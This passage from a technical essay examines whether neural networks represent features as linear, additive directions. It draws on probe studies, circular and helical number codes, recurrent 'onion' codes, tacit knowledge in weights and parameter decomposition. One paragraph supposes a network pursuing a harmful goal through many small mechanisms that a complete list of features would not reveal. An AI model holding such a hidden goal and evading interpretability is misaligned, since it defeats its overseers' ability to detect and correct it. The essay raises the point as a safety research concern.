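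A linear probe can also score poorly because it was trained to predict the wrong variable. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty is 74 percent accurate, worse than the 80 percent Garg obtained by tracking who placed each disc and ignoring the flips. But a probe for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" reaches 99 percent, because the network represents the board linearly from the point of view of the player about to move.

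Even a probe that predicts a feature perfectly doesn't show that the network uses it. For example, a probe can detect whether exactly one of two unrelated properties holds, which the network may have no use for. Intervening on the feature is a better test of whether the network uses it, although steering is often unreliable.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) questions whether a good probe score shows even that the representation is organised linearly. Suppose an input varies in one number $z$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a network represents it as the pair $(z, 5z^2)$. A linear probe reads $z$ perfectly from the first coordinate. But the points lie on a parabola, and a straight-line prediction of the pair from $z$ explains only 13 percent of the pair's variance. The probe ignores the second coordinate, which later layers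 might use.

A network with enough neurons can pass a probe test without any training. Each neuron in a random network computes an arbitrary curved function of the input, and a weighted sum of many such functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In a simulation with two underlying numbers, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 neurons wide.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore propose three further tests. One reverses the probe and asks how much of the activation vector's variance the feature explains. Another checks whether the directions of greatest variation track the feature, and the last checks whether a probe still works on a different kind of input. They applied the tests to image models, using cartoon scenes of four people and two animals whose 12 position coordinates they knew exactly. The main results for DINOv3, a model trained on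 images without labels, were:

| Test | Trained DINOv3 | Same network, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in positions explained by a probe | 88% | 33%, or 66% with a better-tuned probe |
| Variance in activations explained by positions | 18% | 2% |
| Correlation between predicted and true positions, same drawing style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| The same, in a drawing style new to the probe | 0.65 | 0.23 |

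DINOv3 clearly learned something about position during training, but position accounts for a small part of its activity. This is little evidence against linear features, because neither the weak claim nor the strong one implies that 12 features out of thousands should account for most of a network's variance. Kutluozen and colleagues also acknowledge that the variance tests underrate features that are sparse or in superposition. Their result still undermines inferences from a good probe score to how the whole representation is organised.

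Language models also represent some concepts in curved shapes that linear probes can easily decode. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes this for places, which lie on curved sheets, and historical dates, which lie along curved lines.

### From many examples to all features

Some concepts do behave like directions, and refusal and emotion pass the harder test of intervention. More such successes would not necessarily support the strong claim. Lee and colleagues list eleven studies that report linear features and six that report exceptions, but these counts don't measure what share of a network's features are linear. Researchers choose concepts they can name and usually look for them with methods that can only find directions. A researcher who tested only for directions and published only the successes would produce the same list whether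 60 percent of a network's features were directions or all of them were.

Some studies are less exposed to this problem. Park and colleagues took most of their 27 concepts from an existing test set and reported the one that failed, though linear directions are more likely to be found in differences between single words. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried nonlinear probes for place and time and found that they did little better than linear ones. These results are better evidence that the tested features are linear, but they don't show that untested features are too.

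A defender of the strong claim can reply that sparse autoencoders find directions without needing labelled examples. This reply largely answers the worry that researchers find only the concepts they thought to name. The dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet included latents for security vulnerabilities in code, sycophancy and the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying the bridge latent made the model turn its answers to the bridge.

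The worry about method remains, because a sparse autoencoder can only return directions, and people then pick out the latents they can understand. Finding another million latents would strengthen the weak claim, but the strong claim depends on whether the dictionary leaves out anything the network uses.

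## Features with several dimensions, and codes that do not add

The strong feature hypothesis holds that each feature is a single direction and that features combine by addition. Either part could be false while the other is true. As counterexamples, Lee and colleagues list circular codes for weekdays, helical codes for numbers, and a code that stores position as magnitude, but only the magnitude code challenges the claim that features combine by addition.

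### The additive claim

Olah's version of the claim, in the notes that Anthropic published in July 2024, drops the single dimension and requires two properties. Composition as addition means that when several features are active, their vectors add up. Intensity as scaling means that a feature becomes stronger as its vector gets longer, while its direction stays the same. The equation for the strong claim needs only one change:

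$$a(x) = b + \sum_i V_i f_i(x) + e(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and the matrix $V_i$ maps that list into activation space. If every $V_i$ has only one column, this equation reduces to the earlier one.

Treating a vector's length as its feature's intensity restricts the shapes that the feature can take. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle around zero. Halving the vector for Tuesday must give a weaker Tuesday, so each day corresponds to a whole ray from zero, and the days differ only in angle.

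Olah thought that dropping the requirement that features be one-dimensional would matter little, because most of the evidence for linear features concerns one chosen property at a time. Even if the days of the week lie on a circle, Tuesday still corresponds to a direction, which a probe can read and a steering vector can add to.

Olah expected that if features did not add, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights. Multiplying a sum of vectors by a weight matrix $W$ gives the same result as multiplying each vector by $W$ and adding the results, $W(u + v) = Wu + Wv$. A researcher can therefore work out once what $W$ does to the vector for "French" and reuse the answer for every French text. If the vector for a French question were not the vector for "French" plus the vector for "question", each combination would need its own analysis.

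### Irreducible features and the weekday circle

Any two ordinary features can be paired and called a two-dimensional feature, so evaluating the additive claim requires a test for genuinely multidimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are statistically independent or are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds exclude one another, so each breed could have its own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

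A circle passes this test. If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, and 1 or −1 when the first is 0. The coordinates are dependent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that because it looks the same from every angle. Both coordinates are also nonzero almost everywhere. Real data never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how strongly one coordinate depends on the other, under the rotation that makes this dependence smallest, and how many of the points fit into a narrow band around a line.

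Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. Two atoms are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most points. The sparsity penalty favours using more atoms, spread around the circle so that neighbours have similar directions. The team therefore grouped atoms by similarity and rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The search found few other interpretable features, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the method missed them.

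A circle is well suited to calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday = 0 and place day $d$ at an angle of $d/7$ of a full turn. Friday is day 4, at 205.7 degrees, and a step of five days is 257.1 degrees. Together they make 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after removing a full turn, which is the angle for day 2, Wednesday. A network holds coordinates instead of angles, so it would need the formulas

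$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43) and the five-day step at (−0.22, −0.97). The formulas give (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday's position. The dot product of this point is 1 with Wednesday's position, 0.62 with Tuesday's and Thursday's, and lower with the other days', so the network can read the answer using only weighted sums. If the days were on a straight line, Friday plus five would be day 9, and the network would need another step to subtract 7.

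To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so the circles don't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

For the intervention, they fitted a circle to the activation vectors at the starting day's token and moved the point to a different day. They set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts, so that only the circle distinguished one starting day from another. Moving Monday to Thursday in the example should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with one from a Thursday prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score (logit) was on average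 2.58 higher than the original answer's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. Using the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found gave a smaller difference, 2.01, but the plane transferred better between layers: when applied at layer 6, it still gave a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 gave the two answers equal scores.

In another test, researchers varied the point's distance from the centre as well as its angle. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if scaling a feature changes only its intensity. The circle is therefore evidence against the claim that features are one-dimensional, but not against the claim that they add. The intervention shows that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds days by rotation.

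### Helices for numbers

The clearest evidence for addition by rotation comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B do ordinary addition with numbers from 0 to 99. The paper modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a combination of nine terms: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine of $2\pi a/T$ for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this code is a helix with four circles. Position on the period-10 circle corresponds to the last digit. For example, 37 and 47 share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but differ on the line and the period-100 circle.

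To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with a version of the right number's vector. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's score in the layer where the replacement worked best.

| Replacement for the first number's vector | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The actual vector | 8.34 |
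| Helix fit with nine terms | 7.21 |
| The nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial fit with nine terms | 3.09 |

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, when GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads copy the helix for each number to the last token, and MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum. The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it is probably only part of the code for numbers.

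Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B has a circle for months but works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation vector from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and it never output a month. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A circle for the answer didn't appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

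The seven-point rotation is therefore a poor description of how this model adds days. The claim that all features are one-dimensional still fails, because the shared neurons use circles with periods such as 5 and 10. The intervention by Engels and colleagues is consistent with this, since changing the starting day would change the sum under either method.

For other tasks, a single direction is enough. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The numbers lie on a curve in this model as well, but one direction for each number largely controls the answer. An attention head brings in the first number, and the residual stream adds it to the second:

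$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn the numbers into lengths. Changing the two directions separately had almost the same effect as replacing the whole plane, which suggests that the contributions of the two numbers add. MLP neurons then compare the numbers. This case is consistent with both one-dimensionality and additivity. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and these experiments are a reason to specify the task too.

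### Counting characters in a line

The best evidence that a network uses the extra dimensions comes from how a model predicts line breaks in text with lines of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. If lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42, "aluminum." won't fit, because it needs ten more, including the space before it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

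A linear probe explains 98.5 percent of the variance in the character count, but the model stores the count along a twisting curve rather than a line. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form this curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variation takes six dimensions. Replacing only the part of a vector in those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part had an effect mainly where the next token was a line break.

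Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why storing the character count along a single dimension would work badly. First, with 150 evenly spaced points along a ray, either the largest counts would need very long vectors or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish amid noise. Points on a curve can stay apart at similar lengths. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line's width. If each were stored along a single dimension, their product would keep growing as the line filled up, without peaking. With curves, an attention head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the dot product then peaks just before the end of the line. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters left.

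The last step is simpler because the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary through their sum separates words that fit from words that don't. In real text, positions before a line break ranked above other positions in 91 percent of comparisons using this boundary. The curve is clearly not one-dimensional, since the rotation needs more than one dimension, but the final decision relies on addition.

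### A circle as a family of one-dimensional features

A defender of the strong claim can reply that a circle is a family of one-dimensional features, one for each ray. Olah accepts this description and compares a multidimensional feature to "an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features". In practice, a few rays may be enough. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten latents for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with two or three active at a time. Together they reconstructed the curve closely, apart from slight kinks.

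This reply preserves the equation but makes the features less informative. A list of ten latents leaves out the order of the counts and the rotation used to compare them with the line's width. Gurnee and colleagues consider both the latents and the curve valid descriptions, but found that the latents split the mechanism into many small pieces that are hard to follow. A larger dictionary can also keep adding atoms along the same curve, which distorts estimates of how many features remain to be found. If the curve is continuous, no set of rays is special, although Gurnee and colleagues found similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes.

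Olah suggested testing for continuity by checking whether midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on" and "very late on" shift a day's vector towards its neighbours in Mistral 7B. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues also moved a day's vector halfway to its neighbour in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a separate early/late direction moved the prediction by one to two hours.

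Steering around the circle in an early layer gave similar results. The model's output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday circle is seven separate states arranged in a circle. The scores that Engels and colleagues used cannot rule this out, because seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon would also look irreducible, since no line passes through more than two of them.

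If so, the best-known counterexample to the strong claim is weak, because seven overlapping directions could represent the days of the week. The results also support the idea that features add. When Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same excerpt of web text, the context mostly shifted all seven vectors by the same amount and kept their arrangement. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days mostly shortened the vector instead of moving it around the circle. However, days come in discrete steps, so these results are little evidence about quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

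Some features may need more than two dimensions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) asked seven open models what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. In six of the seven, the activation vectors contained a rough sphere from which a linear fit could locate objects it hadn't seen, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The sphere was weak when the prompts weren't about closeness in the sky. They didn't intervene on the sphere, so it is a candidate for a three-dimensional feature but hasn't been shown to play a part in any computation. The additive claim needs a limit, set in advance, on how many dimensions a feature can have, because a single feature with as many dimensions as the layer would fit any activation vector.

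### Position stored as magnitude

Circular and helical features still add together. Recurrent networks pose a more serious challenge. They read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector, the state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to memorise up to nine symbols from an alphabet of thirty and then repeat them in order. GRUs are recurrent networks with learned gates that control how much of each new input enters the state.

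A linear code would give each position in the sequence its own subspace. With thirty symbols and nine positions, it would have to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position, which is a lot for a state of 48 or 64 numbers. In the smallest networks, the gates instead closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

A simplified example shows how this works. Let $E_b$ be the vector for the symbol b, and so on. The state for the sequence b, d, a might be

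$$h = E_b + 0.1\,E_d + 0.01\,E_a$$

The largest part of the state is b, so the network outputs b. It then receives b as its next input and removes it from the state, which leaves d as the largest part. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. If d came both second and third, the state would contain $0.11\,E_d$, so one coefficient would encode both positions.

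They compared three ways of changing one symbol in the stored sequence. The first two in the table swap a linear subspace, either for a single position or for a pair of neighbouring symbols. The third, the onion intervention, adds the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, with a learned scale for each position. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each intervention.

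| Intervention | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The networks with 48 and 64 neurons repeated at least 95 percent of sequences correctly, so they had stored the symbols, but the linear interventions almost never worked. The evidence for a magnitude code is that the onion intervention succeeded where the linear ones failed. Its success alone proves little, because it also worked in large networks that do have separate subspaces. Even a nonlinear probe couldn't decode the state of a 64-neuron network when the probe had to read the whole sequence at once.

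The state is still a sum, so features still combine by addition. But a vector's length no longer represents its feature's intensity, because making d's vector ten times longer moves d to an earlier position instead of making it stronger. A defender of the hypothesis could treat "d in second place" as a separate feature with the vector $0.1\,E_d$. But in the simplified example, "d in third place" would then have the same direction, and no weighted sum could distinguish them.

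The additive claim fails here, but only in tiny networks trained on an artificial task. Larger networks learned separate subspaces. The code also works only when the network reads the sequence in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models could develop similar codes because they have to fit many features into few dimensions, but they didn't test any transformers.

### Which colour goes with which shape

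A plain sum of feature vectors doesn't record which features belong to the same object, however large the network is. Suppose a picture contains a red circle and a blue square, and the network adds the vectors for red, circle, blue and square. A blue circle and a red square give exactly the same total, so a network that responds differently to the two pictures must represent more than this sum. This is called the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates it with a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck.

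The simplest solution they describe still uses addition. Let $x$ be the vector for one object and $y$ the vector for the other. The network multiplies them by two different matrices before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By$$

The red circle and blue square now give $A\,\text{red} + A\,\text{circle} + B\,\text{blue} + B\,\text{square}$. Swapping the colours replaces $A\,\text{red} + B\,\text{blue}$ with $A\,\text{blue} + B\,\text{red}$, so the total is a different vector. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, all these directions are nearly perpendicular, so later neurons can still read them. Attention does something similar, since each head multiplies the information it copies by a matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

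This solution handles binding with features that are still one-dimensional and additive, but more specific, such as "red, in the first object". However, red now has two directions, and a sparse autoencoder would list both without showing that they represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features, and suggest that they could explain why the best direction for detecting a behaviour is sometimes a poor one for steering it. For example, a probe for toxic text might detect the toxicity of the previous word, while the next word depends more on the toxicity of the current one.

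Another solution is the outer product $xy^T$, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Binding each colour to its shape this way gives $\text{red}\,\text{circle}^T + \text{blue}\,\text{square}^T$. Additivity now holds only for combinations of colour and shape. Red has no direction of its own, because its contribution depends on the shape it goes with. With $m$ features there are $m^2$ possible combinations, many of them too rare for a dictionary to find. There are signs that recurrent networks bind features this way, but a search for such mechanisms in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, found little.

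Language models may also bind tokens together by giving them matching identification vectors, as Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023, much as two entries in a database share an ID number. These vectors could be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as different IDs are far enough apart. An identification vector can be added to a token's other features, so additivity still holds. But its direction has no fixed meaning, because the information lies in whether it matches the vector at another token.

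## The view that much knowledge is never explicitly represented

The codes discussed so far all store information in activation vectors, but a network might also have knowledge that it never stores there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about minds in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983). He argued that a system can also know something tacitly, meaning that its behaviour shows the knowledge but none of its parts stands for what it knows. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly without containing a statement of the rules of addition. Dennett was arguing against the principle that there is "no computation without representation", which holds that a system that knows something must contain a part that stands for it, such as a sentence or a formula.

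Smith used this argument against the strong feature hypothesis. A direction for Arabic text is an explicit representation in Dennett's sense, and a list of such directions would leave out any tacit knowledge in the network.

A weight matrix can hold facts in this way. Suppose a layer represents France and Japan by perpendicular directions $s_1$ and $s_2$ of length 1, and the next layer represents Paris and Tokyo by directions $p$ and $t$. The matrix between them could be

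$$W = p\,s_1^T + t\,s_2^T$$

Multiplying $W$ by $s_1$ gives $p$, because $s_1^T s_1 = 1$ and $s_2^T s_1 = 0$. In the same way, multiplying $W$ by $s_2$ gives $t$. All four places have directions, but the fact that Paris is the capital of France is stored only in the weights and has no direction of its own. If models store many facts this way, Smith is right that they need far fewer features than the number of facts they store.

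### The regress argument

Smith's main argument is that explicit representation can't explain everything a network does. Recognising Arabic is a good example:

1. A network recognises Arabic, supposedly because a certain feature becomes active on Arabic text.
2. This explains little without an account of how the network computes the feature and what later layers do with it. A feature that only detects letters of the Arabic alphabet is very different from one that is sensitive to grammar.
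3. If all knowledge were explicit, the network would need further features to represent how to compute and use the Arabic feature.
4. It would also have to compute and use those further features, so the third step would apply again.
5. A network has finitely many parts, so the chain must end somewhere.
6. It therefore ends in a mechanism that computes or uses a feature without any feature representing how to do so.

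Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule. A person can consult a rule well or badly, so consulting it intelligently would require another rule.

The argument is convincing, but it shows only that some knowledge is tacit. One reason to think the amount is large is that activation vectors exist only while a network is processing an input, so between inputs all of its knowledge is in its weights.

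All this is consistent with the strong claim. The neuron that detected French questions had two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, which implement the rule "French and a question". The strong claim requires only that the neuron's inputs and output be features, not that the rule have a separate feature. The regress is more damaging to the idea that a complete list of labelled features would explain the network, which is why Smith directs it at versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

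### Chess rules, deep searches and loop counters

Suppose a network always moves knights legally. It might look up a rule and apply it, but Smith points out that a collection of circuits and heuristics could produce the same moves without any feature for the rule. Finding a representation of the board inside the network wouldn't show which method it uses, because the network would still have to get from that representation to a legal move.

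This example is consistent with the strong claim if the circuits read features such as "knight on g1" and "f3 is free" and write a feature for the move. The claim would fail if hundreds of weak heuristics were active on every move and no small set of directions captured their combined effect, because the activation vectors would then not be sparse sums.

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. It might choose one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep. Smith argues that there may then be no place in the program that represents why the move is better. A defender of explicit representation can reply that the search stores the positions it has examined and their estimated values, and that the final choice must be explicit too. Smith accepts that the choice is explicit but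 argues that the reasons for it may not be.

This example is weak evidence against the strong claim. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code outside its neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. If a network did contain one, the strong claim would require the intermediate positions and values to be features, but it wouldn't require a feature that summarizes why the search came out as it did.

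The loop counter mentioned earlier is a problem only for monosemanticity, because a direction that keeps count is consistent with the strong claim. Smith contrasts the counter with features for the $n$th item in a list, which count something visible in the text.

Tacit goals matter more for safety. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but nothing inside them represents this aim, which they achieve fairly well through many separate behaviours. A network could similarly pursue a harmful goal through many small mechanisms, each of which uses harmless features. A complete list of features could then fail to reveal the danger, even if the strong claim were true. It is unclear how common such goals are in language models. The refusal direction is evidence that explicit representations control at least some of the models' dispositions.

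### Weights as rules

The best reply to the regress treats weights as rules that act on features. Older AI programs often kept facts in a database and used separate rules to derive new facts from them. The program could apply a rule that was not itself in the database. By analogy, the strong claim describes a network's features, which correspond to the database, while its tacit knowledge is in the weights.

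This reply preserves the strong claim but makes it less useful, because understanding the network also requires a description of its weights. Researchers usually look for features first and then for the circuits that connect them. Smith suspects this order may be wrong, and that features are sometimes just a by-product of circuits. Parameter decomposition is a research programme that starts from the weights instead.

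### Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors called parameter components. Each component should correspond to one mechanism. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in weight space implements it. Removing that vector should affect the output only when the network uses the fact.

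The components must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each should also be as simple as possible, measured by the rank of its matrices (roughly, how many independent directions in the input they respond to). Training repeats two steps. The first uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. The second runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them to reproduce the original output, with a penalty for high rank.

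Braun and colleagues also suggest redefining features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination. They describe the components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm".

They first tested the method on the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has five columns, one for each feature, so the obvious mechanisms are five matrices that each keep one column. The columns the method recovered pointed in almost the same directions as the true ones (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11 percent too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two components. The method also separated functions in networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, even when the weights for one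 function were spread over two layers.

However, each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results often depended on extensive tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) addressed the memory use and replaced the gradient estimates. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then adapted the method to text. The same word can matter more to the output in one position than in another, so the estimate of a component's importance has to take other tokens into account.

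### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It works as follows:

1. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices plus a remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$. Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^T$ reads the activation vector along $v_c$ and writes its result along $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
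2. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this value $g_c$.
3. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from off to fully on.
4. It runs the model with these altered weights and compares the predictions with the original ones. It picks some of the multipliers at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
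5. It adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates to reduce the damage, while penalising high importance, frequent use and a large remainder.

The search for damaging combinations catches errors that would be missed by switching off all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent raises a word's score and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test could discard them, but the search can detect that removing only one changes the prediction. The search also rules out a lookup table with one component for each training example, because switching on the components for other examples would spoil the output.

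The method divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at any one token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In their comparison, transcoders (dictionaries trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input) used more latents whenever more were available. This is some evidence that the method finds pieces that belong to the network instead of splitting them ever more finely.

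The reconstruction is far from perfect. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. With all the subcomponents fully on and the remainder left out, the loss was 2.72. With each subcomponent scaled by its importance, the loss was 2.99, which the original model had reached after 9 percent of its training.

One of the clearest mechanisms makes the model attend to recent tokens. It consists of two subcomponents in the second attention layer, each with weights in several attention heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. They are important on 97 and 99.8 percent of tokens, so a researcher who collected the texts that activate them would collect nearly all texts. The rule "look at the previous word" is part of the network's procedure and would be hard to discover by labelling features of the input.

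The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost" in the text "The princess lost her crown". Bushnaq and colleagues traced two main pathways to this prediction. One carries information about gender forward from "princess", and the other responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. Six subcomponents are enough to raise the probability to 0.895. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging settings of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six produce the right word but don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. With a set of 150 subcomponents, the probability under the most damaging settings was 0.443.

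For "The prince lost his crown", six subcomponents are again enough, but the four that carry information forward from "prince" are less specific to gender. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these six, the model predicted "his". The model therefore seems to default to "his" unless something indicates a woman, which may not require a "male" feature.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent active on the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes to, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. They had also chosen the task because it suited their method.

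### Mechanisms made of features

Taking mechanisms as basic doesn't necessarily lead away from the strong claim. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the reconstructed output of a weight matrix at token $t$ as

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $g_{t,c}$ is the importance of component $c$. If few components are important at each token, this is a sparse sum of fixed directions $u_c$, just as the strong claim requires. Shi and colleagues accordingly class parameter decomposition as one of four families of methods for recovering features, along with probes, sparse dictionaries and methods that replace a layer's computation.

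The agreement is weaker evidence for the strong claim than it looks. Bushnaq and colleagues built their decomposition from matrices that each read one direction and write one direction, so it could not have returned a mechanism with several dimensions as a single piece. They could group subcomponents into larger mechanisms afterwards, but rarely did. Their training also preserves the model's predictions, not its activation vectors, so the parts it leaves out could make up much of an activation vector. The strong claim requires those parts to be small.

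It is also unclear whether the parts marked as unimportant really are. After 20 steps of searching for damaging settings of these parts, the model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because a long enough search can exploit harmless noise, but they have no settled standard for how much robustness is enough.

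Each link in their pathway diagrams shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt, but nobody can calculate the model's output from these numbers alone. To replace the original weights with an understandable set of rules, researchers would also have to describe what happens when several subcomponents feed into the same nonlinear neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study this.

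## What each claim predicts and which failures would refute it

The strong, weak and additive claims all allow for a refusal direction, as does the view that much knowledge is tacit. To distinguish these positions, we need tests for which they predict different results. The table shows what each position leads us to expect from sparse dictionaries, circuits (accounts of how earlier features produce later ones) and interventions.

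| Position | Sparse dictionaries | Circuits | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | Growing dictionaries settle on one set of atoms, and what they miss has no effect on the output. | Circuits made only of atoms reproduce behaviour. | Editing one atom changes one thing. |
| Additive claim | Growing dictionaries settle on the same subspaces, but the atoms within a subspace may vary. What they miss has no effect. | Circuits over subspaces reproduce behaviour. | Changing one feature may mean moving several atoms together. |
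| Weak claim | Some atoms match features. Nothing follows about the rest. | No general prediction. | Some edits work. |
| Tacit representation | Even a complete dictionary lacks atoms for much of what the network knows. | A list of features is not enough without an account of the weights. | Some dispositions have no atom to edit. |

The strong claim predicts that editing one atom changes one variable, which may affect many words of output. Editing an atom for "this text is in French" should change most of the words that follow, but not the other features in that layer. A defender could attribute some side effects to interference, because overlapping directions would cause them even if the strong claim were true.

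The first and last rows are compatible, because a network could pass every test in the first row and still store much of its knowledge in its weights.

### Why the bare equation predicts nothing

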